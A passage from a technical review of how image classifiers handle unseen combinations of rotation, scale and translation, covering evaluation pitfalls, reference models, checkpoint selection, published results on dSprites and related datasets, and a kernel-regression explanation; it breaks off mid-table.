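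Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used no augmentation on their MNIST datasets. They knew which transformation separated training from test, and considered using that knowledge off-limits. Camposampiero and colleagues applied random rotations of up to 360 degrees to the images of I-RAVEN, a dataset of simple shapes. This was harmless because angle was not one of the factors they combined, but the same augmentation would make a rotation split meaningless.

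### Lost ink and lost detail

A held-out combination may be new and still give a misleading score because its images contain less information. For example, the frame may cut off part of the object. An MNIST digit fits a 20-pixel box in a 28-pixel frame, which leaves about 4 pixels on each side. If the box is centred, rotating it by 45 degrees puts its corners 14.1 pixels from the centre, just past the edge of the frame at 14 pixels.

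In the 64-cell grid of the previous section, cell 300 holds full-size digits rotated by 45 degrees, and the corners of the box just reach the edge of the frame. Cell 003 holds upright digits shifted by 6 pixels, and the frame can cut off 2 columns. Cell 303 combines the rotation and the shift, so the leading corner reaches 20.1 pixels from the centre of the frame, and the frame can cut off a triangle 6 pixels deep. Few digits have ink in the corner, so the actual losses are smaller. The corner split with c = 1 puts cells 300 and 003 in training and cell 303 in the test, so the test digits can lose more ink than the training digits in either of those cells.

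A canvas 42 pixels on a side is large enough to hold the whole digit in every cell of this grid. But even a full-size digit then spans less than half the width of the picture, and a network built for 28-pixel images needs changes.

Dinh and Deny use another remedy, *wrap-around*, in which pixels that leave one side of the frame re-enter on the opposite side. No ink is lost, and shifts can be undone exactly, but no camera produces such pictures. A digit that fills the 20-pixel box stays whole for shifts of up to 4 pixels and breaks into two pieces when shifted further along one axis. A shift of 14 pixels along both axes breaks it into four pieces, one in each corner of the frame, which a shift along a single axis never does.

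The break in the digit probably matters little for the network in their experiments, because its first layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network detects local shapes, so it could fail on the broken digit even if it could handle the combined shift.

Shrinking also removes detail. At scale 0.55, the 20-pixel box becomes 11 pixels wide, so its area falls from 400 pixels to 121. Starting from larger originals, so that even the "full-size" version is a reduction, and smoothing the image before discarding pixels both help, but a small digit will still contain less detail than a large one.

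The size of the shifts can also matter because many convolutional networks keep only every second position at several of their layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that exact invariance can then be expected only for shifts that are multiples of the network's combined reduction factor. In InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, that factor is 60, so only one shift in 3,600 qualifies. In a small network with a factor of 4, a shift of 4 pixels could be easier than a shift of 2 or 6, whatever the training set contained. It is safer to have multiples of the factor on both sides of the split.

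### Borders and blur that mark the test images

A photograph rotated by 45 degrees within its own frame leaves four black corners, which cover about 17 per cent of the picture. Shrinking it leaves a black margin, and shifting it leaves a black band. In a held-out combination these black areas appear together for the first time, so the network may be failing because of the unfamiliar border.

Azulay and Weiss moved photographs by one pixel and counted how often a network's answer changed. They compared several ways of making the shifted images. In one, they cut a random square out of the photograph and moved the square, which discards part of the scene and slightly changes what is visible at the edge. In another, they shrank the photograph and placed it in a black frame, which keeps the whole scene but looks unusual. They also tried filling the frame with averages of nearby pixels.

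For three networks from the PyTorch library, a one-pixel shift changed the answer in 6 to 7 per cent of cases with the cut-out square and in 18 to 20 per cent with the black frame. The frame may not be the only cause of the difference, since those photographs were also smaller. Still, changing only how the images were built roughly tripled the measured sensitivity.

Barbany Mayor points out that black filling suits MNIST because its background is already black. Dinh and Deny avoid the problem on a patterned background by transforming only the digit and then placing it on a fixed checkerboard, so the border does not depend on the transformation. For photographs, the test image can often be cut from a larger picture, so that real background fills the corners. If rotation is the only factor, a circular mask on every image also works, though it removes about a fifth of the picture.

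Blur is easier to overlook. Interpolation usually takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, which smooths the picture slightly. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0, 1, 0. Moving the bright pixel by a whole pixel leaves it sharp. Moving it by half a pixel spreads it over two pixels at 0.5 each, and a second half-pixel move gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. The total shift is one pixel whether it is made in one step or two, but the blur reveals which picture was moved in two steps.

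In a cross split, a script that resamples the image after each operation smooths the training images at most once and the test images two or three times. The test images are then blurrier than anything in training, which has nothing to do with the pose of the digit. The remedy is to multiply the matrices first and resample the original image once:

$$M = M_{\text{shift}}\,M_{\text{rotation}}\,M_{\text{scale}}.$$

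The factors here follow the order $sRx + t$. This also prevents losing ink that leaves the frame in one step and would have returned in the next.

Some differences remain even if each image is resampled only once, because a rotation by 30 degrees requires averaging pixels while a whole-pixel shift or a quarter turn does not. Shifting every image, including the untransformed ones, by a random fraction of a pixel should even out most of these differences. Dinh and Deny copy the nearest pixel instead of averaging, which avoids the blur but makes the strokes jagged.

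### Dividing the loss with a reference model

Some difficulty will remain after all these repairs, so the experimenter needs to measure it. The usual tool for this is a *reference model*, the same network trained on all cells of the grid, with the same total number of images. Three accuracies are needed, all measured on source images that neither network was trained on:

- $A_{\text{seen}}$, the accuracy of the network under test on its training cells
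- $A_{\text{new}}$, its accuracy on the held-out cells
- $A_{\text{ref}}$, the accuracy of the reference model on those same held-out cells

The loss then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{novelty}}.$$

If the reference model in the invented example scores 90 per cent on the held-out cells, then 96 − 90 = 6 of the 25 points lost are due to difficulty and 90 − 71 = 19 are due to novelty. The reference model gets 10 per cent of the held-out images wrong and the network under test gets 29 per cent wrong, so leaving these combinations out of training nearly triples the error rate.

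The 6 points need some care, because they compare two networks as well as two sets of cells. With the 9,600 images of the earlier example, the reference model gets only 150 per cell, against 300 for a network trained on 32 cells. A fourth measurement, the reference model's accuracy on the training cells of the split, shows how much this matters. Here it is with another invented figure:

| Invented figures | Training cells | Held-out cells |
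|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the split | 96% | 71% |
| Reference model | 95% | 90% |

The reference model's 5-point loss between the two sets of cells is a purer measure of difficulty. The sixth point comes from fewer images per cell. A second reference model with 300 images in every cell would settle this, but it would also train on twice as many images. The two networks should at least share the same pool of source images, class balance and number of training steps.

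Uselis and colleagues found some evidence that the number of training images matters less than it might seem. When they quadrupled the training images, with three values per factor and one partner for each value, the networks' accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 per cent on unseen combinations.

A reference model corrects for missing information but not for unfamiliar artefacts. If the frame cuts off half a digit, the reference model fails too, and the loss counts as difficulty. If triple resampling blurs the held-out images, the reference model can still classify them because it was trained on blurred images. The network under test was not, so the accuracy it loses to blur is wrongly counted as novelty. The images must therefore be constructed carefully even when a reference model is used.

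Published experiments often include something close to a reference model. Camposampiero and colleagues also ran their test with every combination included in training, and almost every network reached perfect accuracy, so little of the loss on their datasets can be due to difficulty. Uselis and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and fitted only a new final layer, using images of all combinations. This tests whether the network's internal features still contain the needed information, a narrower question than whether it could have learned the task from full training data.

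### Letting every cell serve as its own control

A tester can also compare each cell with itself. The balanced split of the previous section puts the cells with remainders 0 and 1 in training. Three more versions use remainders 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 0. Across the four versions, every cell is in training twice and in the test twice. Subtracting a cell's average accuracy when it is held out from its average accuracy when it is in training cancels its difficulty, because both averages use the same images.

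The same method works for the corner split with c = 1. For each of the three factors, either half of the list can serve as the upper values, which gives eight versions. Every cell is in the training set in four versions and in the test set in the other four. Each version has 32 training cells, so a cell has the same number of images whenever it is in the training set.

These versions require more training runs than a single reference model, but they show how much the result depends on which cells were left out. An experimenter who has left out only one corner can't tell whether the network struggles with new combinations in general or just with small, strongly tilted digits.

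### Accuracy in each cell and in the worst cell

Average accuracy over the held-out cells can hide a complete failure in a few of them. Dinh and Deny draw a heatmap with one square for each pair of shifts, so the reader can see where accuracy falls. Quiroga and colleagues describe the Translation Sensitivity Map, a similar plot from earlier work that shows accuracy for each position of the object's centre.

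The measured accuracy in the worst cell is useful, but it is biased downwards. Suppose the true accuracy is 90 per cent in each of 32 cells, and each cell is tested with 100 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 32 figures will average about 84 per cent, even though no cell is really worse than another. With 1,000 images per cell, it would average about 88 per cent. A simple correction is to find the worst cell with one half of the test images and measure its accuracy with the other half.

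Accuracy in the worst cell is a different measure from accuracy under the worst transformation for each image. In his strictest test, Barbany Mayor tries a grid of transformations on every image and counts the image as correct only if the network gets it right under all of them. Even if all 32 cells have an accuracy of 90 per cent, this stricter score can be anything from 90 per cent, if the same images fail in every cell, down to zero, if the failures are spread over all the images. Anyone reporting "worst-case accuracy" should therefore say which measure they mean.

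### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same training script differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the images, and accuracy can vary much more between runs on held-out combinations than on familiar ones. Camposampiero and colleagues tested two networks on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple solids. In their c = 1 test, both networks were essentially perfect on familiar combinations. On held-out combinations, ResNet-50 averaged 34.1 per cent over three runs, with a standard error of 9.3 points, and the smaller ResNet-18 averaged 24.7 per cent, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The 9.4-point difference is about one standard error, so it doesn't show that the larger network is better.

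A training run that fails can look like a failure to generalize. In the c = 3 test on the same dataset, the network ConvNeXt-Small averaged 54.4 per cent on held-out combinations, with a standard error of 27.5 percentage points, but it averaged only 67 per cent on the training images. These figures are consistent with two runs that scored about 82 per cent on the held-out combinations and one that never learned the task, so it is worth checking each run's training accuracy before interpreting the average.

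Repeating the run with new seeds (the numbers that fix a script's random choices) measures only part of the uncertainty. Quiroga and colleagues found that the pattern of invariance inside a network stayed stable across random starting weights but changed with the dataset and the transformation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new starting weights, training settings and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

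A smaller study can use several versions of the split and a few seeds for each. Its error bars should reflect the number of versions, because fifteen runs on five versions sample only five choices of cells.

### Choosing the network on test cells or on familiar cells

During training, an experimenter saves many versions of a network, called *checkpoints*, and has to pick one. The choice matters because two checkpoints with the same accuracy on familiar cells can have very different accuracy on held-out cells.

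Uselis and colleagues choose the checkpoint by its score on the test cells, a method called *oracle selection*. This makes a failure more convincing, because if even the best checkpoint does poorly, an unlucky choice can't be the reason. A high score is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that training produced a good checkpoint at some point, not that anyone could have identified it without the test data.

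When researchers choose a checkpoint using familiar combinations, as Camposampiero and colleagues did, success on unseen combinations is convincing, but a failure may mean only that they missed a better checkpoint.

Accuracy on familiar combinations gives little help in telling a good checkpoint from a bad one, because the scores cluster near 100 per cent. On MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of small objects held by a robot arm, ResNet-18 scored 99.3 per cent on familiar combinations in the c = 1 test and 41.6 per cent on the held-out ones. The one extra combination set aside for validation did not help either, since the network scored 100 per cent on it.

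Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a compromise, *leave-one-domain-out* selection. On a grid, this means leaving out a few training cells at a time, retraining each time, and choosing the settings that do best on the left-out cells. The final network then trains on all the training cells. This method favors settings that generalize to missing cells, and it does so without using the test cells, but it assumes that the left-out cells resemble the test cells. In a corner split the left-out cells may be easier, since no training cell has more than c upper values.

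Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz propose limits for anyone who uses an oracle, which means choosing a model by its accuracy on the test condition. In their own experiments, they evaluate each method on that condition 20 times, once for each choice of training settings, and count only the final checkpoint. Even then, they do not consider the result a valid benchmark, and they ask researchers to label it clearly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts their finding that most of the gains reported on Colored MNIST, a benchmark in which colour is a misleading hint to the digit's label, vanished once researchers stopped using the test condition to choose the model.

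Both scores can come from the same training runs, so reporting both takes little extra work. In the invented example, the checkpoint chosen on familiar cells might score 71 per cent and the one chosen by the oracle 78. Against the reference model's 90 per cent, the novelty loss would then be 19 points for a user who has no access to the test cells, and at least 12 of those points would remain whichever checkpoint the user picked. The reference model's checkpoint has to be chosen in the same way as the one it is compared with, or the difference will partly measure the selection rule. If the oracle also raised the reference model to 91 per cent, for example, the remaining loss would be 13 points.

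## How much accuracy do ordinary networks lose on unseen combinations?

In published tests, networks trained from scratch lose anywhere from a few percentage points to nearly all of their accuracy on unseen combinations. Most of the figures come from three studies, which differ in the factors they combine and in what the network has to predict. Only Dinh and Deny have the network predict just the object's class, and they use the simplest network.

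### Digits shifted along both axes

Their plain baseline is a control for a network with a built-in or learned model of the transformation. It takes each image as a list of 2,352 numbers (28 × 28 pixels in three colour channels), compresses the list to 70 numbers with a single linear layer, and passes these to a small classifier with one hidden layer. It has no convolutions, so its design doesn't link a stroke to the same stroke shifted by two pixels. The images show blue digits on a random pattern of black and white pixels, which the network has to ignore.

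Dinh and Deny test unseen combinations with their cross split of horizontal and vertical shifts. On their heatmap, accuracy falls quickly outside the cross. They give no average, so the test shows a loss without quantifying it.

The test is unusually well controlled, though. Every class appears at the same shifts during training, so a network can't use position to predict the class. Shifted images also wrap around, which keeps all the ink in the frame.

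A separate test measures accuracy on unseen values. The network trains on one transformation at a time, with shifts of up to 4 pixels or rotations of up to 72 degrees in either direction, and is then tested on the full range.

| Transformation | Accuracy within the trained range | One step outside it | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | 78.5–83.3% | 45.1% and 51.1% (−6 and +6 pixels) | 13.6% (+10 pixels) |
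| Horizontal shift | 87.5–89.5% | 78.5% and 80.1% (−6 and +6 pixels) | 28.3% (14 pixels) |
| Rotation | 74.5–79.0% | 30.6% and 31.7% (−108 and +108 degrees) | 25.2% (−144 degrees) |

In the vertical test, an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 83.3 per cent on unshifted digits to 13.6 per cent at +10 pixels, barely above the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine digits. In the rotation test, it falls from 77.3 per cent on upright digits to 25.6 per cent on upside-down ones. The images stay legible, since the network with a built-in operator scores at least 92 per cent at every shift and angle when told the transformation.

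These losses were measured on unseen values, so they provide little evidence about unseen combinations. A digit moved 10 pixels vertically is in a position where no training digit was, whereas a digit moved 4 pixels along both axes combines two shifts that each appeared in training. The 70-point difference between 83.3 and 13.6 therefore can't be used in place of the average missing from the heatmap.

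Accuracy also depends on the direction of the shift. Both axes have the same trained range, but accuracy is 38.8 per cent after a horizontal shift of +10 pixels and 13.6 per cent after a vertical one. A network that receives its pixels as a plain list has no way to treat the axes differently, so the gap must come from the shapes of the digits or from chance variation between training runs.

A convolutional network would probably lose less accuracy on joint shifts, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. It has no similar built-in way to handle rotation.

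### Two factors at a time in a ResNet-50

Uselis and colleagues use a much stronger network, ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. It has two output layers, one for each factor it must predict. In their basic test, each factor has three values, and training covers six of the nine combinations.

Accuracy on those six was close to 100 per cent. On the other three it fell by 27 to 95 per cent, depending on the dataset. That range must describe the worse-affected factors, because every dataset also had a factor for which accuracy fell only a little. The smallest of these losses was 3 per cent, for orientation in FSprites, and the largest was 17 per cent, for object colour in Shapes3D. With coloured MNIST digits, accuracy in recognising the digit fell by about 78 per cent.

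A fall of that size leaves the network below the 33 per cent it would get by guessing among three digits. The design of the split offers an explanation. With illustrative colours, the training cells look like this:

```
           red   green   blue
digit 0     #      #      .
digit 1     .      #      #
digit 2     #      .      #
```

In training, every red digit is a 0 or a 2, but in the test every red digit is a 1. A network that has learned that red digits are never 1s will get all of these test images wrong, which is worse than random guessing. So the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the network can't recognize a 1. It may recognize the shape reasonably well but give more weight to the colour.

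More images of the same combinations did little to help. The fourfold increase in the previous section went from 7,500 to 30,000 images for Shapes3D and the coloured digits, and up to 120,000 for dSprites and FSprites. But in that experiment each value was paired with only one other value in training. If every 0 is red and every red digit is a 0, a network can't learn from another thousand red 0s which of the two properties the label refers to. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that quantity cannot replace variety, but we can infer little from it about how extra images would affect a network that already sees many combinations.

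Uselis and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. In one comparison on FSprites, with each value paired with 13 of 14 partners during training, a transformer scored 66.0 per cent on the missing pairs after training on 60,000 images and 57.3 per cent after training on 120,000.

Adding combinations worked much better. The following results all come from training sets of 60,000 images, and each accuracy is an average over the two factors:

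| Dataset | Partners seen per value | ResNet-50 on unseen pairs | Vision transformer on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

Across the datasets, accuracy on unseen combinations was no better than chance when training covered less than about a tenth of all combinations. It reached 60 to 80 per cent at moderate coverage and passed 90 per cent on most datasets once training covered more than three quarters.

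These thresholds are only a rough guide, because accuracy depends on more than the share of combinations seen in training. Accuracy also rose when each factor had more values but each value kept the same number of partners, even though this lowers the share seen. With three digits and three colours, training on two thirds of the grid left digit recognition below chance. With ten of each, training on 40 per cent of the grid gave 66 per cent digit accuracy. Part of the reason may be that colour predicts the digit less reliably when each colour occurs with more digits. In training, a network that uses only colour can identify the digit correctly half the time if each colour occurs with two digits, but only a quarter of the time if each occurs with four.

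The dSprites experiment combines size with angle, but it doesn't test whether a network can recognize objects in new poses. Every image shows the same heart, and the network has to name the heart's size and angle.

FSprites comes closer. Most of the paper describes its two factors as shape and orientation, but the table of datasets lists shape and colour. If orientation is right, the network in the basic test lost only 3 per cent when identifying the orientation of unfamiliar pairings, but it often got the shape wrong. In the larger test, ResNet-50 saw each shape at 13 of 14 angles during training, yet averaged only 80.1 per cent over shape and angle on the missing pairs. That is a considerable loss for so small a gap in training, especially as Uselis and colleagues used the test set to help pick the best checkpoint.

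### Four factors at once on dSprites

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets, so their study covers far more architectures than the other two. Their dSprites experiment is also closely related to pose, because it combines shape, size and the two coordinates of position. Orientation varies freely in both the training and test images. An image counts as correct only if the network identifies all four factors.

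The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations for different values of the similarity index c. DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional design, and Swin is a transformer. "Separate encoders" means one ResNet-18 for each factor, with nothing shared between them.

| Network | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
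|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.4% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 35.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Swin-Tiny | 19.0% | 79.1% | 50.1% |
| Separate encoders | 61.3% | 99.6% | 97.2% |

On familiar combinations all five networks scored above 99.9 per cent. ResNet-18 loses about 2 points in the mildest test and nearly 79 in the strictest, with the same architecture and the same kind of images. The sharpest fall comes between c = 2 and c = 1, where pairs of upper values disappear from training. That fits the idea that these networks store some pairs of values as single patterns. (The figure for DenseNet-121 at c = 1 is shaky, with a standard error of 13.5 points over three runs.)

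The score of 21.4 per cent counts only images for which all four answers are right, so accuracy on shape alone could be anything from 21.4 to 100 per cent. If the four answers were equally accurate and their errors independent, each would be right about 68 per cent of the time. But the errors might all be in position, in which case the network would name every shape correctly. Errors in position are easy to make, because each coordinate has 32 possible values and an answer that is one step off counts as wrong.

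At c = 0, where the test contains unseen values, every network scored exactly zero on dSprites. The failure Dinh and Deny found for large shifts looks much less complete, mostly because their networks had to predict something different. If no training image carries the label "position 31", a network has no examples from which to learn when to give that answer. In Dinh and Deny's test, a digit at an unseen position is still one of the nine familiar digits, so a classifier has some chance of naming it.

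### What changes with the dataset and the architecture

Losses at c = 1 vary widely from one dataset to another, and so does the benefit of separate encoders:

| Dataset | Factors the network must name | ResNet-18 | Separate encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | three colours, size, shape | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| MPI3D | two colours, shape, camera height, two arm positions | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | type of car, direction it faces, camera elevation | 33.9% | 46.7% |
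| CLEVR | shape, size, material, colour | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| dSprites | shape, size, two coordinates | 21.4% | 61.3% |
| I-RAVEN | shape, size, colour | 11.3% | 76.1% |

Cars3D is the only one of the six whose split involves rotating the object. The cars turn in depth, so each picture shows a different side of the car. This is a different problem from rotation within the picture plane, which rearranges what is already visible. Cars3D also has 183 types of car, and even on familiar combinations ResNet-18 got only 92.9 per cent of the images right.

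Separate encoders improved accuracy on every dataset, by 11 to 65 points, but they add three to six times as many parameters as the original network has. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore built a smaller version, the Attribute Invariant Network, which has a separate first layer for each factor and shares the later layers. It makes the network 6.4 to 16 per cent larger and raises average accuracy on held-out combinations by 23.43 points.

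An ordinary classifier that names only the shape already uses its whole encoder for that task, so it does not need separate encoders. In that respect, the separate encoders are a better guide to such a classifier than the shared ResNet-18 is. They got all four dSprites factors right on 61.3 per cent of the held-out images, so the shape encoder was right on at least that many.

Making the network larger had no consistent effect. Moving from ResNet-18 to the much deeper ResNet-152 raised accuracy from 11.3 to 40.1 per cent on I-RAVEN but lowered it from 85.5 to 74.5 per cent on Shapes3D. Training for longer did not help either. Camposampiero and colleagues gave a ResNet-101 up to 240 times as many updates on three datasets to see whether the ability to combine factors would appear late in training.

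The difficulty depends on more than c. On MPI3D, ResNet-18 scored 55.6 per cent at c = 2, 95.0 at c = 3, 65.5 at c = 4 and 96.0 at c = 5. The thresholds change with c to keep the training share near 60 per cent, so each test leaves out different values as well as a different number of them. The dip at c = 4 suggests that some of those values are harder to combine than others.

### A shape at an unfamiliar size

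Results for single pairs of factors support this suspicion. In pair-wise evaluation on dSprites, the network has to name only shape and size. Training leaves out about 10 per cent of the combinations of three shapes and six sizes, or roughly two of the 18 pairs. Shapes appear at all positions and angles throughout.

Twelve of the fifteen ordinary networks trained from scratch scored 0.00 per cent on the pairs missing from training. One of the twelve, Swin-Base, had also failed to learn the training images. The best of the other three, ResNet-152, reached 17.8 per cent. Separate encoders averaged 84.3 per cent over five runs, with a standard error of 15.7 points, which is consistent with four perfect runs and one poor one.

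The networks scored perfectly on familiar pairs but zero on unseen ones, which is again worse than guessing. This doesn't prove that they failed to recognize the shape, because a network that calls a large heart a heart but reports the next size down gets no credit. The published score doesn't separate shape errors from size errors, so it can't show how often the networks recognized the shape.

Camposampiero and colleagues found that the combination of shape and size was also difficult in MPI3D and I-RAVEN, for almost all architectures. They suggest that this combination may be intrinsically harder than others, perhaps because the two factors interact in producing the image. Pairs such as wall colour and size in Shapes3D were much easier, so experiments with colour are a poor basis for estimating losses under changes of size.

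### Earlier experiments and related tasks

Schott and colleagues, in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, had already tested supervised networks after leaving one corner of the combinations out of training. The networks had to predict the value of each factor as a number, and many of the design features meant to help them generalize were not enough. Camposampiero and colleagues got similar results on dSprites and Shapes3D, but considerably better ones on the photographs in MPI3D. The two studies used different answer formats, image preparation and networks, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the difference.

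In Montero and colleagues' autoencoder experiments, networks that separated shape, size and position more cleanly in their representations did not reliably do better on missing combinations, although such separation might be expected to make recombination easier. They also found shape and size a difficult pair. The earlier caveat about networks that redraw images applies to these experiments too.

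Mason and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, applied the idea of the cross split to image corruptions. They used seven training domains, each with at most one corruption, and 160 test domains that combined several. Most experiments on pose use far fewer combinations, but a corruption such as noise is difficult in different ways from a change of size or position.

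*COGITAO* (2025) is about networks that must carry out transformations. To move or turn an object correctly, a network must keep track of the object's position and orientation, which a classifier can discard. How well a network carries out new combinations of operations is therefore, at best, indirect evidence of how well a classifier recognizes transformed objects.

### Why do the reported losses differ so widely?

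The scoring method alone can greatly change the measured accuracy. Suppose a network identifies every shape correctly on the held-out dSprites images, but gets size and each of the two coordinates right only 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It scores 100 per cent on shape, 70 per cent averaged over the four factors, and 21.6 per cent ($0.6^3$) on getting all four right together, which is almost exactly what ResNet-18 scored at c = 1.

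Accuracy can also depend on whether the split ties the class to the other factors. In Uselis and colleagues' tests with digits and colours, each colour was evidence about the digit in training but misleading in the test. The dSprites split also includes shape, so size and position can mislead a network in the same way. Scores below chance suggest that this is happening, because a network with no information would score higher. Dinh and Deny's heatmap for shifted digits shows that accuracy can suffer even when position gives no evidence about class, which makes it valuable although it lacks an average.

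Some factors are also easier to recognise than others. A network can often measure an object's colour from a small patch, whatever the rest of the image looks like, but recognising its shape depends on the arrangement of many patches. This may be why networks lost relatively little accuracy on object colour in Shapes3D and much more on digit recognition.

Accuracy also depends on the network. On dSprites at c = 1, the multilayer perceptron scored 2.0 per cent on unseen combinations and only 87 per cent on familiar ones. Like the baseline for shifted digits, it has no convolutions, so its results should not be treated as representative of convolutional networks.

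Ordinary networks have no typical accuracy loss on unseen combinations. ResNet-18 alone, tested only on dSprites, lost between about 2 and 79 points depending on c. A loss figure is nearly meaningless without the split, the factors and the scoring rule.

### Which combinations of rotation, scale and translation have hardly been tested?

Rotation is the largest gap. The three studies cover the possible combinations as follows:

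| Combination | Nearest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical shift | Joint shifts of MNIST digits | An average loss, and a convolutional network |
| Scale and shift | dSprites at c = 1 | A separate score for shape, and the same training cells for every shape |
| Rotation and scale | Hearts in dSprites | Different objects to recognize |
| Rotation and shift | None | The whole test |
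| Rotation, scale and shift | None | The whole test |

Camposampiero and colleagues left orientation out of the dSprites split because of an ambiguity that only affects identifying the angle. An experimenter who asks only for the shape can include rotation in the split, since rotating a square doesn't change its shape.

The dSprites dataset already has suitable data for such an experiment, with 737,280 images showing three shapes at 40 angles, 6 sizes and 1,024 positions. A corner split with c = 1 over angle, size and position, using the same training cells for every shape, would test the combinations directly. Using more shapes, and shapes without symmetries, would improve the test.

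Existing results do not show how large the loss would be. With separate encoders, the shape network was right on at least 61.3 per cent of the held-out combinations in dSprites, so it lost at most 39 points there. Using the same training cells for every shape would remove misleading hints from size and position, which should reduce the loss, but adding angle to the split would make the held-out images less familiar, which should increase it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

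## Why does ordinary training fail to fill in the missing combinations?

Ordinary training adjusts a network until it gives the right answers on the training images. Many functions do this, but they give different answers for combinations missing from the training set. Accuracy on those combinations therefore depends on which of these functions training tends to produce. One theory treats the trained network as a way of comparing new images with training images, and predicts when that comparison favours the right class. Another concerns whether each transformation contributes separately to the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an image before giving an answer.

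### A digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and left the upright images of one class out of training. The other nine classes kept all eight angles. A multilayer perceptron, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer all did about as well on ordinary test images as on training images, but considerably worse on the missing upright digits.

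Training for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) did not help, so there was no sign of "grokking", where a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Performance improved when angles were added, and with enough of them the networks recognized the missing pose.

This is a class-dependent split with one of 80 pairings missing. The failure is striking because the training set contained most of the rotated versions of the same handwritten digits. But the design makes the task harder than it looks. Every upright digit in training belongs to another class, so being upright counts as evidence against the right answer. The digits also turn through the full circle, so when the 6 is the incomplete class, the training set contains upside-down 9s, which look like upright 6s but are labeled 9. Perin and Deny averaged over all ten choices of incomplete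 class, so their result mixes this nearly hopeless case with easy ones such as the nearly symmetrical 0 and 8.

### Predicting a label from similarities

To explain the failure, Perin and Deny replace the network with a simpler method called *kernel regression*. A *kernel* is a function $k(x, x')$ that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image $x$ by adding up its similarities to the training images $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

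$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,k(x, x_i).$$

The two classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class. The weights must make $f$ equal the label of every training image exactly, which gives one linear equation per image. The coefficients in these equations form the *Gram matrix* $K$, a table whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between training images $i$ and $j$.

A 2018 result by Jacot and colleagues connects kernel regression to neural networks. If a network's layers are infinitely wide and its starting weights have a suitable scale, each weight hardly moves during training. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives the same predictions as kernel regression with a kernel that depends only on the architecture, called the *neural tangent kernel*. In this limit, the kernel's similarity values for pairs of images determine how the network generalizes.

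### Why the table of similarities repeats itself

Rotating one digit to $N$ evenly spaced angles gives $N$ images, and the kernel's similarity values for all pairs of them form a table. For a multilayer perceptron, the similarity of two images of equal overall brightness depends only on their dot product, the sum of the products of matching pixels. Turning both images by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged, apart from interpolation errors, so the copies at 45 and 90 degrees are as similar as those at 90 and 135. The table is therefore a *circulant* matrix, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

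For two digits A and B, Perin and Deny list the images alternately, as A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on. The full table is circulant only if the two orbits are equally spaced and every image of A is equally similar to its two neighbours from B. Real digits don't meet these conditions, so Perin and Deny make the table circulant by averaging the entries along each diagonal. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, and they check its results against exact kernel regression.

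The Fourier transform of a single row of a circulant matrix gives the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches each basic pattern. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ belongs to the pattern that rises and falls $k$ times around the ring of $2N$ images. The correct labels alternate between +1 and −1 at every step, so they follow the fastest possible pattern, with $k = N$.

Now remove one image from the ring, fit the rest, and predict the label of the missing one. The *spectral error* of the prediction is

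$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle},$$

where $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern, and the angle brackets denote the average of the inverse eigenvalues over all $2N$ patterns. If the true label is +1, the prediction is $1 - \varepsilon$. An error below 1 still gives the right class, and an error above 1 gives the wrong one.

### A worked example with four images

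The smallest useful case has two digits, each upright and upside down, so $N = 2$. Let every image have similarity 1 with itself, $p$ with the other pose of the same digit, and $q$ with either pose of the other digit. One row of the table reads $(1, q, p, q)$, and the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_0 = 1 + p + 2q, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_3 = 1 - p, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1 + p - 2q.$$

Suppose turning a digit upside down changes it a good deal, so that $p = 0.2$, while the two digits resemble each other somewhat, with $q = 0.4$. The eigenvalues are 2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Their inverses are 0.5, 1.25, 2.5 and 1.25, with an average of 1.375. The spectral error is 2.5 / 1.375, or about 1.82, and the prediction is −0.82. Kernel regression puts the missing image firmly in the wrong class. (Solving the three training equations directly gives the same number.)

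| Own other pose, $p$ | Other digit, $q$ | Spectral error | Prediction (true label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
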